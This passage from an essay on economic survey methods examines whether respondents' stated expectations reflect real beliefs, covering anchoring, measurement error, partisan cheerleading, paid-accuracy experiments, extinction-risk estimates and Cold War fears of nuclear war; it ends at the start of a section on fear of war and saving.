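
The true shares are probably lower, since people are more likely to claim an opinion they lacked than to deny one they had. In smaller surveys, more people reported an earlier expectation of inflation in Turkey and Argentina, where prices have risen fast. In Germany, 81% of firm managers and 70% of households reported one. In Japan, people reported an earlier expectation in fewer than 25% of cases across all the questions. Andre and colleagues suggest that Japan's stable economy or norms of modesty may explain this, and they left the country out of their main results. If modesty is the reason, the measure partly reflects social norms, which makes comparisons between countries unreliable.

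Having a stake in a subject makes less difference to whether people have an expectation about it than economists would expect. Among Americans who said that a subject mattered a lot to them, 37% had no expectation about it before being asked. Two thirds of people who had recently traded stocks had an expectation of stock returns, compared with 41% of everyone. Among people who had recently bought a durable good, 65% had an expectation of inflation, compared with 60% of everyone. About a third of these buyers therefore had no inflation forecast to help them time their purchase.

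People who form an expectation on the spot can still draw on what they know. If about half of Americans under 65 have never estimated their chance of dying before that age, then many HRS respondents probably first estimated their chance of reaching 75 during the interview. Yet their answers distinguished people at higher risk of dying from people at lower risk. For example, a woman whose mother died at 58 can use that fact when an interviewer asks for a percentage, even if she has never estimated one before.

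Andre and colleagues used an AI chatbot to interview 502 Americans, and the results fit this account. People who had formed their inflation forecast during the survey still mentioned four considerations on average. They were 11 percentage points more likely than others to mention recent shopping trips and 23 points more likely to call their forecast a guess or a gut feeling. People who already had an expectation more often mentioned the central bank, recent inflation figures and the news.

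### Sensitivity to context

People who have to work out a number during the survey depend on what comes to mind, so small details of the survey should influence them more. To test this, Andre and colleagues asked 2,953 British adults to forecast the return on the UK stock market. Everyone first read a short explanation of what a return is, which used 2% as its example for a random half and 20% for the others. The example contains no information about next year's return, but people who saw 20% gave forecasts 4.1 percentage points higher. The difference was 4.9 points among people who had no expectation before the survey and 2.6 among people who had one.

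People without an earlier expectation tend to be less numerate, which might have explained the result. Andre and colleagues therefore gave 1,188 other people a high example on some questions and a low one on the rest, and told them the examples were random. The same person was still more easily influenced on subjects where they had no earlier expectation. The evidence for inflation is weaker. Among 4,204 Americans, the example moved forecasts by about 5 points whether or not people had an earlier expectation, and the small difference between the two groups' average shifts depends on how the analyst treats extreme answers.

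Context can also influence forecasts without suggesting a number. In *The Psychology of Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2026) asked Dutch respondents to recall their own financial or health troubles before forecasting inflation and home prices. Recalling these troubles changed people's forecasts and the reasons they gave for them, even though a past illness doesn't help predict home prices. They propose that people imagine the future economy by drawing on experiences that resemble it, and that a reminder changes which experiences they recall. The changes in the forecasts depended on how closely the recalled experience resembled different states of the economy. A general drop in mood wouldn't easily explain that pattern, though emotions also influence recall in their model.

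A respondent who arrives at a number this way is trying to forecast, so her answer is not expressive. But it is not a settled estimate either, since she would have given a different number if she had recalled something else.

### Responses to information that fade

The information experiments in the previous section left open whether people had believed their first answer. Andre and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 3,056 Americans, telling half of them that professional forecasters expected inflation of 2.7%. This lowered their forecasts by 3.1 percentage points, compared with an average forecast of 7.3% among people who weren't told. The effect was 0.8 points larger among people who hadn't already formed an expectation.

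Even people who had no expectation before the survey did not fully adopt the professional figure of 2.7%. If both groups started from about the same average, as they did in the main survey, people without an earlier expectation moved roughly 80% of the way to that figure, and people with one moved about 60%. Keeping part of a first answer is therefore only weak evidence that a person believed it before the survey.

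Two or three days later, the effect had shrunk by 1.7 points among people without an earlier expectation and by 0.8 points among people with one, which erased the difference between the two groups. A researcher who measured beliefs only right after giving the information would overstate how much people without an earlier expectation had learned. This fading may also help explain why information experiments often find only small effects on behavior weeks later.

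### Familiarity and accuracy

People who have thought about a question before are often, but not always, closer to the truth. Andre and colleagues had a benchmark, such as a professional forecast or a long-run average, for fourteen of the thirty questions. People who already had an expectation were closer to the benchmark than those who didn't on eight questions, about equally close on three, and further away on three. They were more confident in their answers on all fourteen.

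They were further away on some questions, including the chances of a recession and of a stock market crash. People who already had an expectation put the chance of a recession at 57% on average, compared with 39% among those who didn't. Thinking about a disaster may make it seem more likely, or people who already fear one may think about it more. Either way, a considered answer about a disaster can be higher and more confident than an improvised one without being more accurate.

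### Attenuation

Investors' choices usually respond to their stated beliefs much less than theory predicts, and random error in the answers is one possible reason. Let each answer be the sum of the respondent's true belief and an error that has nothing to do with her belief or her choice. Then

measured slope = true slope × variance of true beliefs ÷ variance of answers,

where the variance of answers is the variance of true beliefs plus the variance of the errors.

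Suppose people put 4 percentage points more of their savings into stocks for each extra point of return they actually expect, and half the variance in their stated expectations is error. The measured slope is then 4 × 0.5 = 2, because unusually high answers are partly due to error. If two groups' answers differ by 10 points, their true beliefs differ by only 5 on average, so their shares in stocks differ by 20 points rather than 40.

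The finance literature has an extreme case. In a standard model that the economist Robert Merton published in 1969,

share in stocks = (expected return on stocks − safe return) ÷ (risk aversion × variance of stock returns).

In a portfolio model with a risk aversion of 5 and a return variance of 0.04, both typical values, one extra percentage point of expected return should raise the share held in stocks by 1 ÷ (5 × 0.04) = 5 percentage points. Giglio and co-authors' 2021 study of investors, as summarised by Andre and colleagues, reported that the model implies a rise of 4 to 6 points but the actual rise was about 0.7.

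Random error could explain this gap alone only if it made up 82 to 88% of the variance in people's answers. In the Dutch study that asked people twice about their survival, it made up 30 to 50%. That much error would reduce a slope of 5 to between 2.5 and 3.5, so something else must also weaken the link between investors' beliefs and their portfolios.

Andre and colleagues show that part of the explanation is whether investors had a belief before the survey. The 2,953 British respondents forecast the stock market return, then divided an imaginary £10,000 between a stock fund and a savings bond paying 3%. For each extra percentage point of expected return, people who already had an expectation put 1.38 percentage points more of the money into stocks, compared with 0.75 for people who didn't. Among forecasts below 10%, which exclude the wildest guesses, the increases were 5.39 and 2.75 points.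 The 5.39-point increase is within the range the model predicts, although no real money was at stake.

The slope is about half as large for people without an earlier expectation. Error could explain this difference if it made up half the variance in their answers and none of the variance in the other group's. But people without a forecast may also invest by rules that don't require one. Andre and colleagues tested this with 2,063 British adults, who divided £100 between stocks and a savings bond knowing that ten of them would receive the proceeds. The division was initially set to 20% in stocks for a random half of them and 80% for the rest. Respondents could change it freely, but the higher starting point still raised the share they put in stocks by 29 percentage points among people without an earlier expectation and by 15 among people with one.

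Among people who changed the division, those without an earlier expectation were almost twice as likely to split the money equally, perhaps for the same reason that others answer 50 in a survey.

People without an earlier expectation were not much more inclined than others to accept whatever answer is preselected on a form. In a game about sharing money with a stranger, a similar preselected choice influenced them only slightly more than it influenced others, and the difference could easily be due to chance. In another survey, of 965 American investors, those without an earlier expectation were 14 percentage points more likely to have kept the investments their retirement plan had chosen for them. They may save for decades without using the number they give to a survey.

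In the experiment with the 2% and 20% examples, however, people did act on improvised numbers. Among those without an earlier expectation, the 20% example raised forecasts by 4.9 points and the share of the imaginary £10,000 they put into stocks by 6 points. Among those with an earlier expectation, forecasts rose by 2.6 points but investments hardly changed. The example may also have made stocks look more attractive apart from its effect on forecasts. Even so, the result supports the earlier concern that people in the investment experiment on inflation may also have acted on forecasts they had just made up.

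Random error in people's answers makes it harder to see how their beliefs relate to their choices, but it tends to cancel out in the average as the number of respondents grows. A suggestive example that pushes everyone's answer in the same direction can make the average wrong while leaving the differences between people intact, and adding respondents doesn't correct this bias.

### Very small probabilities

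Random error doesn't cancel out near zero, because people can err upwards but can't give an answer below zero. If 100 people all believe that an event has a one-in-a-million chance, but 90 of them say 0% and the other ten carelessly say 10%, the average answer is 1%, ten thousand times what everyone believes.

The percentage scale gives people little practice with very small probabilities. A respondent who learns from the HRS's rain example that "very unlikely" means 10% has only the numbers from 0 to 9 left for anything less likely, from a house fire to a meteorite strike.

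The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people forecast, found out how much this matters for estimates of human extinction risk. From June to October 2022 it held a tournament in which 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and 80 experts estimated the risk of various catastrophes. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants' disagreements persisted through four months of discussion. Alongside the tournament, the institute asked 912 college graduates some of the same questions. Most of the graduates were from Britain and the United States, according to a post the institute wrote with Bridget Williams.

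The institute then asked these graduates a different question. It first showed them ten events with their probabilities, including tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X in a "1-in-X" chance that humanity will go extinct by 2100. The table gives the median answers.

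| Respondents and format | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, percentage | 6% | 3% |
| College graduates, percentage | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, "1 in X" after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The graduates' median for extinction from any cause fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, which is a factor of 750,000. Their median for extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000. With about 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths and a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530, so a government could hardly justify the same budget for both.

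The follow-up changed several things at once. Respondents answered in odds instead of percentages, they had just seen a list of rare events, and they were considering the question for a second time. The format alone may have had some effect. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive a "5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone trying to express how small a risk feels would therefore give a lower probability in odds than in percentages. The paper also recommends frequencies for probabilities below 1%, but it advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, which the graduates had to do.

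The examples probably mattered more. The median answer of 1 in 15 million is just below the lowest probability on the list. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says that the institute later removed the lowest examples, and that several respondents then chose the lowest number that remained. He adds that they may be badly calibrated, or may only be trying to say that they think the risk is very low. In the second case, the list turns a vague but sincere belief into a precise figure.

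We can't treat the lower figure as the public's real belief, revealed by a better question. Assuming a constant annual hazard, a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction between 2022 and 2100 implies a hazard of about 1 in 1.2 billion per year, while the graduates' 5% implies about 1 in 1,500. At the lower hazard, humanity could expect to last for over a billion years, far longer than any mammal species is known to have lasted, and few of the graduates can have meant that.

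Respondents who thought the chance was tiny could have said 0 or 1, yet at least half the graduates said 5 or more, so a lack of small numbers on the percentage scale can't fully explain the 5% either. They may have thought of 5 as a small number. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. A journalist asked her for the chance that AI would cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, she replied that she had to be an optimist, and when pressed said "maybe like 15%".

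Other surveys that ask for percentages also get answers well above zero. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%. In the Rethink Priorities survey, the median answer about AI was 15%, although the most common answer was around 1%. Agreement between surveys with similar formats shows that the format gives repeatable results, but all of them could share the same bias.

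The comparison is therefore strong evidence that the level of such an answer depends on how the researcher asks, but weak evidence about whether people have any belief at all. In both formats, the graduates gave AI a smaller chance of causing extinction than all causes together, as they logically should. The ratio was also similar, at 2 to 5 in percentages and 1 to 2 in odds. This is only modest evidence that they had some belief, because people who pick a number near the bottom of the list for both questions would also produce a ratio not far from one.

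As of 2024 the institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts, whose percentages may also depend on the format. Many of them had considered the question before the tournament, so the results of Andre and colleagues suggest that examples would influence them less than they would influence the public, though they might still have some effect.

Researchers can test which format works better by asking about rare events whose frequency they know, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Karger described early results from one such experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others. The results came from only a few hundred people, and Karger didn't yet know whether they would hold up.

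## Tests of whether answers express party loyalty or mood

Examples and answer formats can mislead a respondent who is trying to estimate a probability, but a better format won't fix an answer that expresses party loyalty or mood. Researchers have looked for such answers mainly in American politics. After a presidential election, tens of millions of people have a reason to sound cheerful about the economy and about as many have a reason to sound gloomy, before the new president has changed any policy.

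Suppose a man whose candidate has just lost says there is a 70% chance that unemployment will rise within a year, but privately thinks it is 40%. If a researcher pays him for accuracy, he should move towards 40%, because using his answer to complain about the election now costs him money. He should also spend like someone who believes 40%, since buying a car, for example, doesn't express his politics. If he believes 70%, payment shouldn't change his answer, and his choices should match it.

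### Spending after elections

Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou (2023), in *Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending*, compared what people said with what they spent after the 2008 and 2016 elections, when the White House changed parties. In surveys, people close to the winning party became much more optimistic about the economy relative to others. Administrative spending data, which don't rely on self-reports, showed no effect of these shifts. Party also influenced stated expectations much more than it once had.

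Other researchers have found that partisans do act on what they say, but the result is fragile. In 2009 Alan Gerber and Gregory Huber found, using quarterly data from American counties, that taxable sales after a presidential election depended on whether the county leaned towards the new president's party, as the survey answers would predict. In 2017 Mary McGrath reported that this pattern disappeared when she left out only Texas in the 1996 election, and that it did not appear in two later elections.

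In 2022, Rupal Kamdar and Walker Ray found that a single common factor, which they call sentiment, explains much of the variation in survey answers about the economy. They also reported that sentiment varies with party and is correlated with spending decisions. The correlation with spending is ambiguous on its own, because people whose incomes are rising have a reason both to be cheerful and to spend. But Gillitzer and Prasad also found in Australia that shifts in sentiment led people to change their actual purchases of durable goods.

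Gerber and Huber compared counties, and Mian and co-authors also inferred people's politics from where they live. Comparing places hides much of any difference between persons:

difference between places = difference in party shares × difference between the parties' supporters.

If the winner took 65% of the vote in one county and 35% in another, and his supporters raise their spending by 2% relative to his opponents, spending rises by only 0.3 × 2% = 0.6% more in the first county than in the second. A factory opening in either county could hide a difference that small or produce one. The administrative data are therefore strong evidence against large partisan changes in spending but weaker evidence against small ones.

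### The country's economy and one's own

Partisans who sincerely believe their answers may still have little reason to change their spending. In *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses*, a Bank of Canada paper, Koh, Monninger and Wang (2026) argue that household spending depends on what people expect for themselves, and that elections mostly change what they expect for the country. They examined the 12 US presidential elections from 1980 to 2024 using the University of Michigan's survey, and also used the New York Fed's survey for the last three.

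For each question, they estimated

answer = α₀ + α₁ × Democrat + α₂ × winner's supporter + α₃ × after election + α₄ × (winner's supporter and after election) + other characteristics.

The coefficient α₄, the partisan shift, measures how much the winner's supporters changed their answers after the election, compared with the loser's supporters. The table gives α₄ for the last three elections, all of which changed the party in power.

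| Question | Survey and scale | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that national unemployment will rise | New York, 0 to 100 | −7.4 | −7.7 | −11.2 |
| Chance of losing one's own job within a year | New York, 0 to 100 | not detectable | not detectable | −2.4 |
| Country's business conditions a year from now | Michigan, 0 (worse) to 1 (better) | +0.16 | +0.17 | +0.22 |
| Own finances a year from now | Michigan, 0 (worse) to 1 (better) | +0.07 | +0.12 | +0.14 |

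The New York answers fit the argument well. After each election, the winner's supporters became less worried about national unemployment relative to the loser's supporters, while fears about their own jobs hardly changed. Job fears shifted only in 2024, and that shift is only weakly distinguishable from zero.

The Michigan answers suggest that partisanship affects personal expectations too. People's expectations for their own finances shifted between two fifths and two thirds as much as their expectations for business conditions in the country. Inflation may explain part of this shift. Koh and colleagues found that people whose party won expected lower inflation, and so expected their income to buy more, but their forecasts of wage growth in dollars didn't jump. The Michigan question is whether the family will be "better off", so respondents can take prices into account.

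Neither survey recorded party affiliation for most of these years, so Koh and colleagues guessed it. They used a national election study to learn how people of a given age, sex, education, income and region tend to vote, then assigned each respondent the more likely party. Where the Michigan survey did ask about party, the guess was right only about 57% of the time, and tossing a coin would be right half the time. If the two parties are equally large and the guess is right for a share a of each, then

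measured difference = (2a − 1) × true difference.

If 57% of the guesses about people's party are right, a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 1.4. The guesses for the New York survey are probably better, because they also use race and state, but the real partisan shifts must still be larger than those in the table. Wrong labels may also have hidden a shift in people's fears for their own jobs. The contrast between the two New York questions is more reliable, because the errors shrink both shifts in the same proportion.

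This contrast doesn't show that the answers about the country are expressive. A woman who sincerely changes her mind about national unemployment has little reason to change her estimate of her own job risk. Suppose she sees a 14% chance of losing her job if national unemployment rises and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If she raises her stated chance of a national rise by 11 points, about the largest shift in the table, her stated chance of losing her job should rise by only 0.11 × 4 = 0.44 points. That would be hard to detect in a survey, even one that recorded every respondent's party.

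Koh and colleagues applied the same idea to spending by putting the measured changes in belief into a standard model of household saving. The model predicted much larger changes in spending than people reported in the New York survey if households treated the national unemployment rate they expected as their own risk of losing a job. If they used their stated chances of losing their own job instead, it predicted modest changes, close to those reports. People can expect a recession but keep spending because they think their own jobs are safe, so the flat spending of partisans is weak evidence that they don't believe what they say about the country.

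Investments are a better test of beliefs about the national economy, because share prices depend on it. Meeuwis and co-authors reported in 2022, using the accounts of millions of households, that after the 2016 election likely Republicans moved money into stocks and likely Democrats moved money into safer assets. These investors risked their savings on what they said they expected. However, a small share of them accounted for most of the movement, so the result doesn't show that the typical partisan believed their own stated expectations.

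Partisans may also have ordinary economic reasons for their optimism. In the New York survey, people who expected changes in taxes or benefits to help their own household also tended to expect lower unemployment and inflation. Koh and colleagues suggest that people expect their party to help them personally and assume that what helps them will help the country. This assumption is poor economics, but people who make it are reporting what they believe about the future rather than showing support for their party.

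Gallup's daily surveys from 2008 to 2018 show a similar contrast between personal and national questions. In *Economic evaluations and partisan faultfinding*, Zilinsky and Bisbee (2025) compared questions ranging from "Do you have enough money to buy the things you need, or not?" to ratings of economic conditions "in this country". They used a machine-learning model to predict each answer, then shuffled one characteristic at a time among respondents, such as party, and measured how much worse the predictions became. Party helped most in predicting answers about the country and least in predicting answers about personal finances.

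The surrounding questions mattered too. Until the end of 2012, Gallup asked about money in the same interview as health, stress and weight. In January 2013 it split the daily sample of 1,000 into two groups and asked one group the money questions alongside questions about the president, trust in government and policy. Zilinsky and Bisbee found that even answers about personal finances then became more partisan, although the wording hadn't changed. Because they compared answers before and after the change rather than running an experiment, something else in 2013 could have contributed.

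Zilinsky and Bisbee accept that their data can't show why party matters more in answers about the country. Respondents may be expressing loyalty to their party, or they may know little about the national economy and use the one clue they have, whether they trust the person in charge of it. Someone who thinks the president is incompetent can sincerely conclude that unemployment will rise.

### Paying for accuracy

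Researchers can try to separate partisan cheering from sincere belief by paying for correct answers. In a preliminary paper, *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) did this for inflation forecasts before and after the 2024 election. They surveyed 1,000 Americans from an online panel in September 2024 and 1,017 in March 2025. About half of the second group had also taken part in the first survey.

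Everyone received $2 immediately and a second payment a year later. For a random half of the sample, the second payment didn't depend on their first inflation forecast. The other half could earn up to $10, depending on how close a forecast came to actual inflation. The table compares the two halves' first forecasts, which respondents made before receiving any information about inflation.

| Forecast for the next year | Democrats, not paid for accuracy | Democrats, paid for accuracy | Republicans, not paid for accuracy | Republicans, paid for accuracy |
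|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, median | 2.0% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| September 2024, mean | 2.1% | 0.2% | 7.3% | 2.4% |
| March 2025, median | 5.0% | 4.0% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| March 2025, mean | 14.9% | 6.3% | −1.6% | −0.6% |

When they were not paid for accuracy, Republicans expected more inflation than Democrats under a Democratic president and much less under a Republican one. Rholes and Wabitsch measure this gap as the area between the parties' cumulative distributions, which is the average number of percentage points one party's forecasts would have to move to match the other's. Comparing two of their four groups, they found that payment reduced the gap from 8.6 to 2.2 points before the election and from 18.2 to 6.1 points after it, an average reduction of about 70%. They conclude that most partisan disagreement about inflation is cheap talk, meaning answers people give because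 nothing depends on them.

The effect after the election looks smaller when measured by medians. The gap between the median Democrat and the median Republican fell by a little over a third, from 3.2 points to 2.0. Before the election it fell from 1.0 point to 0.1, but the gap was small to begin with. Much of the 70% must therefore come from extreme forecasts, which affect the distance between distributions far more than they affect the median. A Democrat who says 60% may be furious with the president, but she may also be careless or confused about percentages.

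Rholes and Wabitsch point out that payment had its largest effect on Republicans before the election and on Democrats after it, although the task and the money stayed the same. They argue that differences in information or fixed ideologies alone would not have produced this switch. They are right that political control influences the unpaid answers, but respondents may still be answering honestly. A respondent who answers quickly may think only of the president she dislikes and say that prices will soar. If she has money at stake, she may also remember that her rent hasn't changed for a year. She believes both answers, and payment changes how long she thinks. Political scientists call the quick reasoning congenial inference, because a person draws the conclusion that suits her side from whatever comes to mind first.

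Several results suggest that payment made people think more. Those paid for their first forecast were 13 percentage points less likely to give a round number than those who weren't. In September 2024, payment also reduced the mean forecast of Independents, who had no party to support, from 8.4% to 3.4%. But some Independents may lean Republican, since payment changed their answers much as it changed Republicans' answers in both surveys.

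Practice has a similar effect, even when respondents aren't paid for accuracy. Rholes and Wabitsch compared respondents to the New York Fed's survey in reliably Republican and reliably Democratic states. Among people who were optimistic about the economy, the two groups' forecasts differed by 2.7 points for those in their first four interviews and by 0.8 for those who had taken part more often. The experienced respondents had no greater financial incentive to answer honestly, so they had presumably learned something about inflation or about the question. Among pessimists, the gap did not narrow. It was 1.5 points in the early interviews and 1.6 in later ones.

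The experiment also tested how people use new information. After their first forecast, everyone saw the Federal Reserve's inflation forecast and could revise their own. Among people not paid for accuracy in either forecast, Democrats moved about 95% of the way to the Fed's figure and Republicans about 88%. Among people paid for accuracy in both, each party moved about 90%. Payment closed the gap by making Democrats less responsive. Some of the unpaid Democrats' apparent trust in the Fed may have been expressive, or the paid Democrats may have thought more carefully about their first forecast and so been surer of it.

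In most other experiments, expressive answers make up a smaller part of partisan disagreement. Across 44 American studies with about 71,000 respondents, Democrats' and Republicans' answers differed on average by 19% of the scale's length. Researchers tried to discourage expressive answers by paying for accuracy, asking for honesty, or letting people first say what they thought of the president or party in question. These methods and a few others reduced the difference by a quarter, to about 14%. Payment alone reduced it by about a third.

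Party also explains less of what people say than the gaps suggest. Across more than 500 combinations of a question and a treatment, the average Democrat's and average Republican's answers were closely correlated, at 0.81 without treatment and 0.86 with it.

These results are compatible with the 70% for inflation forecasts. Most of the pooled studies used scales with fixed ends, which limit how far a careless or angry respondent can be from everyone else. Inflation forecasts have no upper limit, so a few people who say 50% can greatly widen the gap between the parties, and paying respondents can narrow it by persuading those few to reconsider. The evidence for expressive answers is also stronger on economic conditions than on many other topics. And a treatment can remove most of a partisan gap but leave most disagreement in place, because members of the same party disagree with one another.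 Koh and colleagues estimate that party accounts for no more than about 10% of the variation in people's expectations for the national economy.

Some respondents give answers they don't believe. After Donald Trump claimed that his inauguration had drawn a larger crowd than Barack Obama's, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of both and asked which crowd was larger. About 15% of Republicans chose the photograph that plainly showed fewer people, compared with 4% of Democrats. More thought would hardly have changed those answers, since the photographs showed which crowd was larger.

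In other cases, it is hard to tell whether payment makes people more honest or makes them try harder. If people lie to support their party, strong partisans should lie most and change most when paid, but in the pooled studies treatments reduced the difference between the parties' answers by about the same proportion for strong and weak partisans. Larger payments should also work better than smaller ones, but the two experiments that varied the amount found no convincing sign of this. In two of the three experiments that compared them, simply asking for honesty or accuracy worked as well as money. These results suggest that treatments work partly by getting people to pay attention. But when Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar let respondents choose what information to consult before answering, payment changed their answers without changing their choice of sources, which favours the view that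 unpaid respondents had been misreporting.

Payment can also lead respondents to look up the answer or guess what the researcher considers correct. Respondents asked about next year's inflation can easily find a professional forecast, and two partisans who copy the same forecast will agree whatever they believe. The paid investment choices in the earlier inflation experiment are less open to this objection because respondents gave their forecasts before they knew that money would depend on inflation.

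### General pessimism

Party loyalty is only one source of mood. A person who is naturally gloomy, or who has had a bad year, may give high chances to every unpleasant event a survey asks about. Kamdar and Ray's single sentiment factor seems to support this explanation, since it implies that people who are pessimistic about one part of the economy tend to be pessimistic about the rest.

A simple model shows what such a factor can reveal. Let

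answer to a question = belief about that event + effect of mood.

If mood accounts for a share s of the variation in the answers to each of two questions, and people's beliefs about the two events are unrelated to each other and to mood, the correlation between the answers is s. A correlation of 0.3 between fear of burglary and fear of illness would then mean that mood accounts for 30% of the variation in each.

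But someone who expects a recession should also expect higher unemployment, weaker business and lower share prices, so her answers will correlate even if mood has no effect on them. Kamdar and Ray's factor could therefore reflect a coherent view of the economy as well as a general mood. Expecting high inflation together with a weak economy looks more like gloom, since a weak economy often holds prices down. But many people think inflation itself makes them poorer, as the Dutch respondents in the inflation experiment seemed to.

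Rholes and Wabitsch found that economic optimists expected less inflation than pessimists, and that paying respondents for accuracy reduced this difference but didn't eliminate it. The remaining difference is hard to attribute to venting, because the payment gave people a reason to answer accurately instead. Mood may still have influenced what they believed, since a gloomy person can sincerely overestimate a danger.

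People's expectations for themselves and for the country are also closely related. On a scale from 0 to 1, respondents to the Michigan survey who expected their own finances to improve rated the country's future business conditions 0.43 higher than those who expected their finances to worsen. The partisan shift after an election was only 0.13 in the same estimate. Koh and colleagues think that people use their own lives as evidence about the economy, and the relation persisted when the researchers controlled for the economic news that respondents remembered. But a lasting difference in temperament would produce the same correlation, and it might also influence which news people remember.

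The New York survey gives some reason to prefer their explanation. Workers who put their chance of losing their job 10 points higher also put the chance of rising national unemployment 2.4 points higher. But people's stated chances of finding a new job within three months had no detectable relation to their expectations for national unemployment. Someone who is pessimistic in general should be pessimistic about both.

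Elections also test general pessimism, because losing one puts many people in a bad mood at once. If mood drove all their answers, supporters of the losing party would become more afraid of losing their own jobs and more worried about national unemployment. In the New York survey, only their worry about national unemployment clearly rose. Errors in guessing respondents' party could hide a modest change in their fear of job loss, and the Michigan answers about personal finances did shift. Still, a passing political mood seems to affect workers' answers about their own jobs much less than their answers about the country. A permanently gloomy temperament is harder to rule out, because an election doesn't change it, and it could produce the overstatement that Penrose and La Cava found in the same workers year after year.

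## Studies of beliefs about nuclear war and a predicted end of the world

Nuclear war and religious prophecies of the end of the world are the closest cases to extinction for which researchers have compared people's beliefs with what they do with their money. Like extinction, a nuclear war between two countries had never happened, so people who expected one in the 1980s had no past rate to compare with their fears, and it would strike everyone at about the same time. A worker who overstates her risk of losing her job, by contrast, can see a year later that she kept it. Fear of a layoff is also a reason to save more, while expecting the world to end is a reason to save less, because it might leave nobody to spend the money.

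### How an expected catastrophe shortens the horizon

People save largely for their own old age and for their heirs. Slemrod (1982), in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, reasoned that a war that kills both the saver and her heirs removes both motives. In his model, a person divides her spending between now and n years from now so that

value of an extra dollar now = value of an extra dollar then × [β(1 + r)]ⁿ × q.

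Here r is the interest rate, β is a number that is lower for more impatient people, and q is the chance that no war has killed her by then. If q falls, a dollar saved is worth less to her, so she spends more today. Firms also have reason to invest less, because a war could destroy a factory before it pays for itself.

To see how strong this effect should be, we need to turn a stated probability into an annual hazard. If the danger is the same every year, then

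h = −ln(1 − p)/T,

where p is the stated chance that the event happens within T years and ln is the natural logarithm. A 50% chance within ten years gives h = 0.693/10, or about 6.9% a year. (The formula treats the danger as continuous. The chance of the event within any single year is slightly lower, at 6.7%.) To enjoy a payoff 30 years away, a person has to get through three such decades, so its weight in her plans falls to ½ × ½ × ½, or one eighth. For her saving, this is like losing nearly 7 percentage points of interest every year.

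The table applies the formula to several answers, assuming that the catastrophe would be fatal.

| Stated chance | Annual hazard | Remaining weight of a payoff 30 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 5% within 10 years | 0.5% | 86% |
| One third within 40 years | 1.0% | 74% |
| One half within 40 years | 1.7% | 59% |
| 50% within 10 years | 6.9% | 12.5% |

The annual risk implied by an answer depends on the period as well as the percentage. The median answer of 15% for extinction from AI by 2100 implies an average risk of only about 0.2% a year.

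How much less people would save also depends on how willing they are to shift spending from one part of life to another. In Slemrod's simple model of two thirty-year periods, a 20-point rise in the chance of dying in a nuclear war before the second period lowers the saving rate by 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points, and a 5-point rise lowers it by 0.4 to 1.6 points. He also mentions responses that the model leaves out, such as retiring earlier or building a bomb shelter, both of which people would first have to save for.

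### What people said about nuclear war

During the 1980s, Gallup asked people in up to 33 countries to rate the chance of a world war within ten years, from 0 for no chance to 10 for certainty. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance at 50% or more, according to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992). By 1989 the share had fallen to 29%.

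These shares probably overstate how many people had thought about the question and settled on even odds. A respondent with no idea may choose 5 because it is the midpoint of Gallup's scale, just as others say 50 when asked for a percent chance. The published share counts such respondents together with people who were nearly certain of war.

When people were asked about a longer period, their answers implied a much lower hazard. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies, most of them surveys of American adults. On average, a sample in Pittsburgh put the chance of nuclear war within their lifetimes at one third, and a sample in Chicago put it at one half. If these people expected to live another 40 years, their answers imply a hazard of 1.0 to 1.7% a year, at most a quarter of the 6.9% implied by even odds within a decade. The comparison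 is loose because the samples and wording differ. But European workers also gave nearly the same chance of losing their jobs within 3 months as within 12. People asked about war may likewise have reported how threatening it felt without adjusting much for the period.

The higher answers were probably too high. In polls from the 1950s and 1960s, between 40 and 65% of Americans with an opinion expected a world war within five years. If the chance had really been 50% in every decade from 1950 to 1990, the chance of avoiding a world war for all four decades would have been one in sixteen, so the fact that none occurred is evidence against the answers, though not proof.

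*Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* reports that Americans worried more about a third world war when the big powers threatened each other or moved troops. People may have been updating an estimate of the risk, but the amount of alarming news could have had the same effect. *Apocalypse now or later* (Lauriola 2024) studied Italians' perceptions of the risk of nuclear war in the first six months after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Perceived risk fell as online headlines about the war became steadily less frequent between March and July and less fearful between March and May, although the fighting continued. Some of the decline may have been reasonable, since each week without escalation was slight evidence of a lower risk, but some of it probably came from reading about the war less often.

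Fiske found that the typical American seldom worried about nuclear war, expected to die if it came, and didn't write to politicians about it, sign petitions or join organisations. She compares the average citizen to a friend who had a one-in-three chance of dying of cancer, believed she couldn't change her odds, and went on with her normal life.

This inactivity is poor evidence that people didn't mean what they said. Few people do anything political beyond voting, and Fiske found no sign that they thought their own efforts would make a difference. Someone can sincerely believe in a one-in-three chance of nuclear war and still see no point in signing a petition. Saving is a better test because people control how much they save, and the money is useful to them only if they live to use it or leave heirs who can.

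### Fear of war and saving

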